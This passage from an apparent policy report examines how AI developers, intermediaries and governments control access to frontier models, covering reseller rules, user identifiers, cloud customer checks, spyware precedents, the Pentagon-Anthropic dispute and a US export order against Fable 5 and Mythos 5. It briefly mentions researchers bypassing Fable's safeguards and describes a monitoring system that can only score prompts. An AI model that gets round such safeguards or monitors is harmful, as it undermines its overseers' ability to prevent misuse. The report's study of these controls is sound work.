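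OpenAI tightened its rules on distillation in the same update. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to prepare training data for a competing model, or to grade answers for one, even if someone else does the training. A reseller would therefore break the rule if it stored its users' conversations and sold them to a rival laboratory for training.

The approval rule mainly simplifies enforcement against resellers that never apply. OpenAI no longer has to prove that an unapproved reseller's users did anything harmful, because selling direct access without approval is itself a breach. It still has to find the reseller, which will look like one ordinary customer or many. Some established partners may notice little change, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that existing agreements still apply, including any express permissions in them.

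### Telling users apart without naming them

OpenAI lets businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a code that stays the same for a given end user. It advises businesses to create the code by scrambling an email address or internal account number, so that OpenAI can tell when requests come from the same person without learning who that person is.

If a business sends no identifiers for its individual users, OpenAI can act only against the whole account. After repeated dangerous requests to GPT-5, it sends a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. If the business sends identifiers, OpenAI can delay an answer while it runs further checks on one user, or block only that user. On its cyber models, OpenAI may suspend an entire organisation that has not set up identifiers. If the organisation has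 set them up, OpenAI may suspend only the user who made the requests, after warnings and a human review.

Suppose that 20 of the reseller's 10,000 users are offenders, and that OpenAI identifies 16 of them but also flags 10 honest users. Identifiers let OpenAI stop those 16 by blocking 26 people instead of all 10,000. The 10 honest users may have trouble getting back in because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. OpenAI also expects the reseller to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. If the reseller finds that OpenAI blocked someone by mistake, it may therefore have to issue that person a new identifier, while refusing to do the same for offenders.

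Routers have their own reasons to support identifiers. OpenRouter, a large router, warns that requests sent without one share a single identity, so a block that one person triggers may affect a customer's entire account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar feature that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Identifiers can therefore work even when a request passes through two companies, such as an app maker and then a router, before it reaches the developer.

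But the developer has to trust the intermediary to assign the codes honestly, and a reseller that profits from a heavy user has a reason to assign them dishonestly. OpenAI's general guidance recommends identifiers without requiring them. The codes also do not identify a person across services, because two routers that each scramble their own account numbers will give the same scammer different codes. To enforce bans jointly, the routers would need to compare something more lasting, such as the keyed codes calculated from passport numbers described earlier, and users would then lose some of the privacy that the identifiers were meant to protect.

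### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud companies resell other firms' models and also rent out computers on which customers can train their own models or run open-weight ones. The developer of an open-weight model cannot review how these customers use it, but the cloud company knows who is paying for the computers.

In a 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed using this position to oversee the training of frontier models. The US government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it to cover only the most advanced projects. Above the threshold, providers would verify their customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to build its own expertise and seek agreement with other countries, since customers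 could otherwise rent computers abroad.

The case for checking cloud customers rested partly on a comparison with restrictions on chip sales. A government that allows a chip to leave the country has little control over it afterwards. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and suspend access at any time, so rules on cloud access can be more precise. Customer checks would also help with remote use, which export controls cover poorly because they were designed mainly for physical shipments.

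A high threshold would suit a scheme aimed at frontier laboratories, but it would miss most of the offenders in the threat reports. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, which a cloud provider would be unlikely to miss. The fraud ring might only want an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters to write a million messages of about 200 tokens (word fragments) each. At roughly 60 billion operations per token, this would take 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times below the threshold. One chip could finish the job in little more than eight hours, or in a few days if it ran at a tenth of that speed.

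In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and of its beneficial owners. Providers would collect details such as addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks. They would also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could restrict or ban accounts linked to particular people or countries.

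This proposal would cover the fraud ring if it rented a single server from abroad, though a director who let the ring use a genuine passport might still pass the identity check. It would not cover the lender if the lender were an American company. Even a customer whose identity is well established could misuse a rented computer unnoticed, because the provider does not normally read what its customers' models generate.

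The proposal depended on two executive orders. Trump signed the first, on identity checks for foreign cloud customers, in January 2021. President Biden signed the second, which added the reports on AI training, in October 2023. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the legal basis for the training reports, but he left the 2021 order on identity checks in place. Neither part binds cloud companies unless the department issues it as a final rule.

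### Large platforms and small ones

The argument for placing duties on intermediaries is that they have information the developer cannot get. A reseller can see a user's name, payments and complaints, and when one person uses several models for the same project. It also earns money from every user it admits, so it has little reason to turn anyone away if it bears none of the consequences of misuse.

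However, an approval process favours companies that can afford it. A start-up with three employees may be just as honest as a large company, but it cannot run an investigations team. Huxiu argues that the process could protect large routers from competition and says OpenRouter is best placed to pass. OpenRouter reportedly serves more than 5 million developers. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe announced that it would buy OpenRouter, for about $7.5 billion according to press reports. Huxiu also suggests that OpenAI is moving part of the cost of supervision onto its intermediaries.

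OpenAI has a conflict of interest as well. Routers make it easy for customers to switch from GPT to a competing model, and OpenAI now has a say over the businesses that run them. Its usage policy sets no criteria for approval or deadline for decisions. OpenAI has said that its enforcement will be consistent and proportionate, and that it will reconsider a restriction if an intermediary makes meaningful changes. Huxiu notes that OpenAI gave no details of how this would work.

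The security case for strict user checks is stronger for the most capable models than for ordinary ones. A router that resells exploit development to strangers lets them bypass the developer's access tiers, so it should have to check those users as strictly as the developer would. For a model that mainly writes and translates, fraudsters have many substitutes, and the same duties would drive out small resellers for little benefit. OpenAI could ask intermediaries that sell ordinary models in modest volumes for only identifiers and a working contact for abuse reports, and fully review the rest.

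An intermediary could promise strict checks and not carry them out. OpenAI could test its approved intermediaries by posing as invented customers. *Global Shell Games* used this method to test firms that set up companies. An intermediary that accepted a customer with a false name could lose its approval, whatever its size.

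## When the customer is a government

An interior ministry can bypass resellers if the developer will sell to it directly. If officials open ordinary accounts under false names, the developer can ban them as it would any other impostors. A ministry that applies openly is harder to judge, because the developer has to decide whether to serve that government at all, which of its bodies to serve and for what purposes. A promise to obey the law also restrains a government less than a lender, because a government can change the law. A government may also review AI models itself and misuse that power.

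### Which governments count as authoritarian

The country lists that developers already use are a poor guide to which governments are repressive. Anthropic, for example, serves the United Arab Emirates, although it has linked Emirati officials to a covert influence operation.

A reviewer who wants to exclude repressive governments could use a published index. Freedom House, an American organisation that long received most of its money from the US government, scores countries out of 100 and rates them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden surveys thousands of experts and sorts countries into two kinds of democracy and two kinds of autocracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit rates countries on a scale from full democracies to authoritarian regimes.

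The indexes classify some large countries differently. V-Dem has classed India as an autocracy, while Freedom House calls it Partly Free and the EIU calls it a flawed democracy. The choice of threshold matters even more. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies among 179 countries at the end of 2024, so a developer that refused all of them would turn away about half the world's governments. The ratings also come out only once a year, so a country that has just had a coup keeps its old rating until the next edition.

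An index is therefore more useful for deciding how closely to examine an application than for deciding the outcome. The developer should choose its index and threshold in advance and publish them. Otherwise its sales staff could pick whichever index gave a valuable customer the best rating.

### A country list, an agency test and a use test

Suppose the health ministry of a country that all three indexes place in their lowest group asks for hosted access to a frontier model. The ministry wants to detect outbreaks from clinic reports and send patients appointment reminders. It holds records on 20 million people, including their names, phone numbers and diagnoses.

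A reviewer working from a list of barred countries would refuse the ministry at once. This approach takes little effort and is predictable, and the ministry cannot persuade the reviewer to make an exception. But patients lose a useful service because of what their country's police do.

An agency test excludes the police, the military, the intelligence services and any other body whose main work is coercion. The health ministry would pass, even though the security service might be able to demand its records. Governments have used hospitals for coercion. In Bahrain in 2011, security forces detained wounded protesters in the country's main hospital, along with doctors who had treated them. The test also requires the reviewer to know how the state works, because a harmless-sounding statistics office may report to the secret police.

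Under a use test, the reviewer would divide the application into parts. Outbreak warnings need only the number of cases at each clinic, so the reviewer could approve them without letting the model process any names. For the reminders, the model could write the message and the ministry's own software could add the name and phone number. The reviewer would refuse a tool that searched named patients by injury, diagnosis or location. The use test gives the best result, but it takes the most work and depends on the reviewer being able to see what the ministry does later.

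| Test | Decision on the health ministry | What the reviewer needs to know | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country list | Refuse | The country's rating | Denying a harmless service, or trusting a well-rated state |
| Agency test | Approve | What the body does and who can give it orders | Missing data that passes to the police |
| Use test | Approve outbreak warnings and reminders, refuse searches of named patients | What the system does, before and after approval | Missing a change of use |

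The tests work better together. The country's rating could determine how much evidence the reviewer asks for, and the agency test could exclude the secret police before the reviewer considers their declared purpose. The reviewer would then apply the use test to the remaining applicants. The developer should also require the ministry to report any other body that gains access to the system, though a secret law could forbid this.

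Anthropic already combines the agency and use tests. Under its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, it may allow "carefully selected government entities" to analyse foreign intelligence with its models, for example to combat human trafficking or identify covert influence campaigns, while keeping its bans on censorship and domestic surveillance. The company decides for itself whether the contract and safeguards are adequate, and a refused agency cannot learn from the phrase "carefully selected" what it would have to change.

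### Limits inside a secret network

Military and intelligence agencies often run models on classified networks that outsiders cannot see, so a use test is very hard to apply after approval.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic made for national security customers. Claude Gov's monitoring system only gives each prompt a risk score and, unlike the safeguards on ordinary Claude, cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter the model or switch it off once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

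The court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have learned that an agency had broken the policy only if somebody told the company. The model's training might still have led it to refuse some requests, but a request to summarise a thousand people's movements can look the same whether they are foreign soldiers or American protesters.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives the developer more control. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates its own classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearance are involved. OpenAI believes this lets it independently verify that the Pentagon does not use the models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke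 the terms.

This is stronger than a contract alone, but OpenAI's staff may not have enough context to interpret a flag, and secrecy rules could prevent them from telling the public about a breach. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This restriction makes some weapons impractical, but a model in a distant data centre could still help choose targets.

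OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bans the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its policy. Two days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. Because this ban covers only deliberate tracking, it may not protect Americans whose data turns up in a search for somebody else.

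A developer could also ask for evidence that reveals no secrets, such as monthly counts of requests by type, or for an inspection by an independent auditor with a security clearance. If the developer suspects a breach, it can withhold the next version of the model. This gives it real influence, because an AI model soon falls behind its competitors, but a government may regard that influence as a threat.

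### The precedent of commercial spyware

Spyware companies were selling governments powerful tools for lawful use long before AI developers faced these decisions. The best known is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus software can take over a phone, read its messages and turn on its microphone. Israel's defence ministry had to license each export. NSO said it sold only to vetted state agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. Each sale therefore passed two reviews, one by the company and one by Israel.

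In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. He had received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons, and he sent them to the researchers instead of opening it. People targeted in Mexico included journalists and supporters of a tax on sugary drinks.

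In July 2021 a group of news organisations led by Forbidden Stories published an investigation based on a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected. NSO denied any connection with the list, and a number's presence on it did not prove that anyone had attacked the phone. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37.

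Some of the governments that misused spyware were democracies. Poland's government disclosed in 2024 that its security services had used Pegasus spyware against nearly 600 people between 2017 and 2022. The targets included opposition politicians, although some of the others may have been criminal suspects. A reviewer who relied on a list of authoritarian countries would have approved the sale to Poland.

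Both reviews took place mainly before the sale, but the abuse came afterwards. NSO said it did not see whom its customers targeted, and that it investigated when it received a complaint. In 2021 it reported that it had cut off five customers since 2016. But people who do not know they are being spied on cannot complain. Israel also had reasons to approve sales, since journalists found that it had used export licences to improve relations with other governments.

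The US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List in November 2021, saying they had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials. Israel then reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. In 2023 President Biden barred US agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a risk to national security or that foreign governments had used for repression.

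NSO stayed in business after the listing. In May 2025 a jury ordered it to pay about $168 million for attacks on WhatsApp users. A judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. American investors bought control of the company the same year.

Paragon, a competitor also founded in Israel, presented itself as a more ethical supplier that sold to democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people, including journalists, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy after an Italian journalist and several activists said they had received warnings. That August, the US immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon that the Biden administration had paused.

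Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to try to set common rules. In April 2025 more than 20 governments backed its voluntary code of practice, which asks them to control exports, set legal limits on their own use of spyware and help victims. Israel was not among the first supporters. The code may make it easier to criticise governments that break it, but so far the US listing and WhatsApp's lawsuit have put more direct pressure on sellers.

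An AI developer that hosts its model can observe its customers, an advantage NSO said it lacked. The developer gives up this advantage when it lets a government run the model where the developer cannot see it.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled those services for the unit but kept its other contracts with Israel, including work on cybersecurity.

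Microsoft reached this decision by examining its own records, such as accounts, contracts and internal messages, without reading the unit's data. The same approach could help other providers that have promised not to read a customer's files, because a bill for an enormous amount of storage can show that the customer's stated purpose is incomplete.

The case also shows how much Microsoft depended on outsiders for information. In May 2025 it said an earlier review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, so Microsoft probably acted too late to prevent much use of the recordings.

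A country list would not have helped, because Freedom House rates Israel as Free. It rates the West Bank and Gaza separately, as Not Free. People controlled by a government they cannot vote out have little protection from its democratic institutions, so a reviewer needs to ask whom a government agency will watch as well as where the agency is based.

### Data centres and investment in the Gulf

Gulf governments can be customers, hosts and investors at once. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. In November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state, to each import the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

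Supporters of these deals argue that Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that it is better for them to use American technology under American conditions than to buy from China. Opponents fear that chips or technical knowledge could reach China. They also object to giving more computing power to governments that imprison their critics. The United Arab Emirates has held Ahmed Mansoor, the activist from the Pegasus case, since 2017.

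The risk of supplying AI to a government depends largely on who operates the computers. An American company that runs the data centre and offers only hosted access keeps control over how customers use its models. No developer has that control if a local company runs open-weight models on its own chips. Storing a frontier model's weights in the country adds another risk, because the government could seize the building that holds them.

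Government investment in a developer creates a conflict of interest. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round. A government with a small stake cannot order a developer to approve its interior ministry as a customer, but a developer that hopes for more investment has a reason to be lenient. One remedy is to let an outside reviewer decide applications from any government that has invested in the developer.

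### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 Anthropic had removed many of its usual restrictions for the department, which could use the model for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic still banned the two disputed uses. That month, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts.

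In February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

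In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent this. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence.

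The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might rest on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous". The department mainly argued that a supplier should not have the final say, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's permission. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Michael also said he came to doubt that the software would keep working after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

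Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. However, the record does not support the fear of a sudden shutdown, because Anthropic could not reach a deployed model and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

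Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function; no bad motive needed |
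| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The difference comes partly from the laws, because the appeals court applied a 2018 statute with a broader definition. The court accepted that Anthropic has no switch to turn Claude off, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use old models forever. On this reading, being able to change or withhold the next version counts against a developer.

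Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law to target deliberate subversion, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Neither court disputed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could also treat a company as a security risk after it openly refused a contract term.

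Anthropic therefore remains excluded from Pentagon systems, but Judge Lin has blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had shifted about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)). He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

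On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

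The Pentagon's dispute over Claude shows that the US government can punish an American developer for applying a use test to it and trying to limit what officials do with a model. The same government can also decide which customers get a new model, as it did during the GPT-5.6 preview. Nobody has shown, however, that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

### China's registration system

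In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register if their services could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship, runs the system under rules that took effect in August 2023. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that a company has to test for. Regulators in many countries would recognise some of them, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The list also includes content that undermines "core socialist values", encourages the overthrow of the state or harms the country's image.

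The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

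Officials also run their own tests. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that one company had failed without being told clearly why and had asked its competitors what to change. This uncertainty encourages companies to censor more than the rules require.

The rules do not cover tools that an organisation builds for its own use and does not offer to the public. The Chinese police unit that used Claude Code to write reports on sensitive incidents would probably not have had to register the system. The review protects the government from what a model might tell the public, but does little to stop officials from using a model against citizens.

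China's standard is more open than the US executive order, whose threshold is classified. Publishing the criteria is valuable, but it does not make a review fair if the criteria require censorship.

### Safeguards on the reviewers

If a law on deployment review lists grounds for refusal, those grounds should cover only serious harms, such as help with weapons or attacks on computer systems. The law should also forbid officials to consider a model's political views or its developer's criticism of the government. Courts would have to enforce this, because an official can describe criticism as a security problem. RUSI uses the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics.

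The people who gain from a decision should not make it. Under Secretary Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and also wrote the memo that called the company a risk. The Pentagon's regulations assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over the task for AI, but Judge Lin found that nobody had changed the regulation. Israel's interest in spyware sales and a developer's interest in Gulf investment create similar conflicts of interest.

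A late hearing is of little use to a company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict. The court ruled more than five months later, after most of the Pentagon's work had gone to competitors. Governments sometimes have to act quickly, so a law could allow an emergency restriction that expires after 30 days unless an independent judge confirms it.

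The response should also go no further than the problem requires. The law required the Pentagon to conclude that no milder measure was reasonably available, but Judge Lin found no record of which ones it had considered. If a supplier will not accept a contract term, the obvious response is to buy from another. The government should need evidence that a company might sabotage its product before applying a label that warns other customers away.

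These rules would not expose secret abuses. Citizen Lab found the attack on Mansoor, and journalists discovered the recordings on Microsoft's servers. Lawmakers could help by protecting researchers and whistleblowers, and requiring agencies to tell people about surveillance once secrecy is no longer necessary.

Developers should accept similar limits on their own power to choose between governments. They could publish the wording of the exceptions they grant to public bodies, as OpenAI did for part of its Pentagon contract, and state how many bodies have exceptions and in which countries. Outsiders could then see whether a developer applied the same rules to repressive governments that had invested in it as to those that had not.

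## Enforcing restrictions across borders

A developer can close a customer's account anywhere in the world, but the customer can still return under another name, buy chips to run an open-weight model, or continue the fraud that led to the ban. Stopping this requires government action, but many of the people a reviewer wants to keep out live beyond the reach of the American police. Governments rely mainly on export controls, backed by prosecutions and agreements with other countries.

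### How export control works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. BIS publishes a list that gives each controlled item a classification number, and exporters use that number and the destination to determine whether they have to apply. For example, an advanced AI chip needs a licence to go to China, but usually not to Germany.

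The German sale still needs a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, or if the exporter knows that the chip will be used for a forbidden purpose, such as work for Chinese military intelligence. The controls also apply after the chip arrives. If the German buyer resells it to China, American law treats the sale as a re-export and requires a licence, even though the seller is German and the chip left the United States legally.

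If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export, even though the technology hasn't left the country. A colleague with American citizenship or permanent residence can see the same material without a licence.

BIS can also restrict an item that is not on its list by writing to one company to say that a certain export now needs a licence. The requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that these "is informed" letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

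### Why a hosted model fits badly

These rules assume that something changes hands. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and the customer receives only answers.

| Question for the exporter | AI chip | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the item? | A chip with a classification number | Unclear: the weights, the model as a whole or each answer |
| Where is it going? | The delivery address | Wherever the user signs in, which a VPN can hide |
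| Who is the end user? | The buyer, who may resell it | The account holder, who may share the account |
| What is the end use? | What the buyer declares | What the provider can see in the requests |
| What is a re-export? | Shipping the chip to another country | Perhaps passing on access or answers |
| What is a deemed export? | Showing the chip's technology to a foreign national | Perhaps letting a foreign national type a prompt |

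BIS long held that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

Much of the legal argument is about the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires someone to release technology or source code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release. Fable's users never see its weights or source code.

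The deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay compares this with distillation, in which a customer copies part of a model by asking it enough questions. The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, but it is hard to see why laborious copying should make a chatbot a controlled release when it does not do so for an ordinary program.

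Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a theory that avoids this problem. Under this theory, a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. Instructions for building a restricted missile part could qualify, but a translated letter could not. A developer could enforce such a rule with classifiers that block particular answers, but the theory would not justify an order covering a whole model.

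Even if access were clearly an export, a provider would struggle to apply a rule about nationality. Account details such as an email address, payment card and IP address do not show a user's citizenship. To identify foreign users, the provider would have to ask every user for a passport, including Americans. The rule would be even harder to apply to business accounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into coding tools, sales software and automated agents, some of which switch to the newest model automatically. To comply, such a company would need to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose work passed through the tool.

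### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Officials then learned of the report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, and told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, not a phone call. Politico reported that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Dario Amodei resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week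 government standoff*).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. He cited a rule about military intelligence and a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power.

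The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. It left its older models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

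More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published a letter of support on 14 June, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the next day. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

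Lutnick relaxed the restriction on 26 June. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Bove reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline, so Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government's real concern was who the users were, because Mythos had a short list of known customers and Fable was open to anybody.

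On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He gave Anthropic's promise to detect and address security risks as one reason, according to a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for government research. Access to Fable resumed worldwide on 1 July. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to other partners, including those abroad.

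### Was the evidence strong enough?

Anthropic's case against the order rests on its comparison with weaker models, which reproduced the Amazon researchers' results. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. If the comparison is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have obtained everything in the Amazon report from a Chinese model.

Anthropic is the source for nearly all of this, and it had a great deal to lose. It says that testers at the Commerce Department's CAISI found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after it added a classifier to block the reported technique. The comparison covers only this technique, so it can't rule out a better one that nobody had reported. The government has not published its own assessment. Critics also pointed to Anthropic's marketing. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and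 Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Even if the jailbreak had been serious, nationality was a poor basis for the order. A jailbreak works equally well for an American extortionist, whom the order did not cover. A government worried about a faulty safeguard would normally want the model recalled for everyone until the company repaired the safeguard. No American statute provided for such a recall, so the Commerce Department used the law it had. The result was something like a recall only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. If Anthropic had held passport records for every user, it could have kept Fable running for Americans, including any who meant to misuse it.

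The department withdrew the order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, leaving open whether access to a model is an export. The withdrawn order still has influence. Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers that ignore the June executive order, although compliance is formally voluntary.

### Users in allied countries

The order applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian spy agency. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britons from the best American models. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, thought the order might lead Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China.

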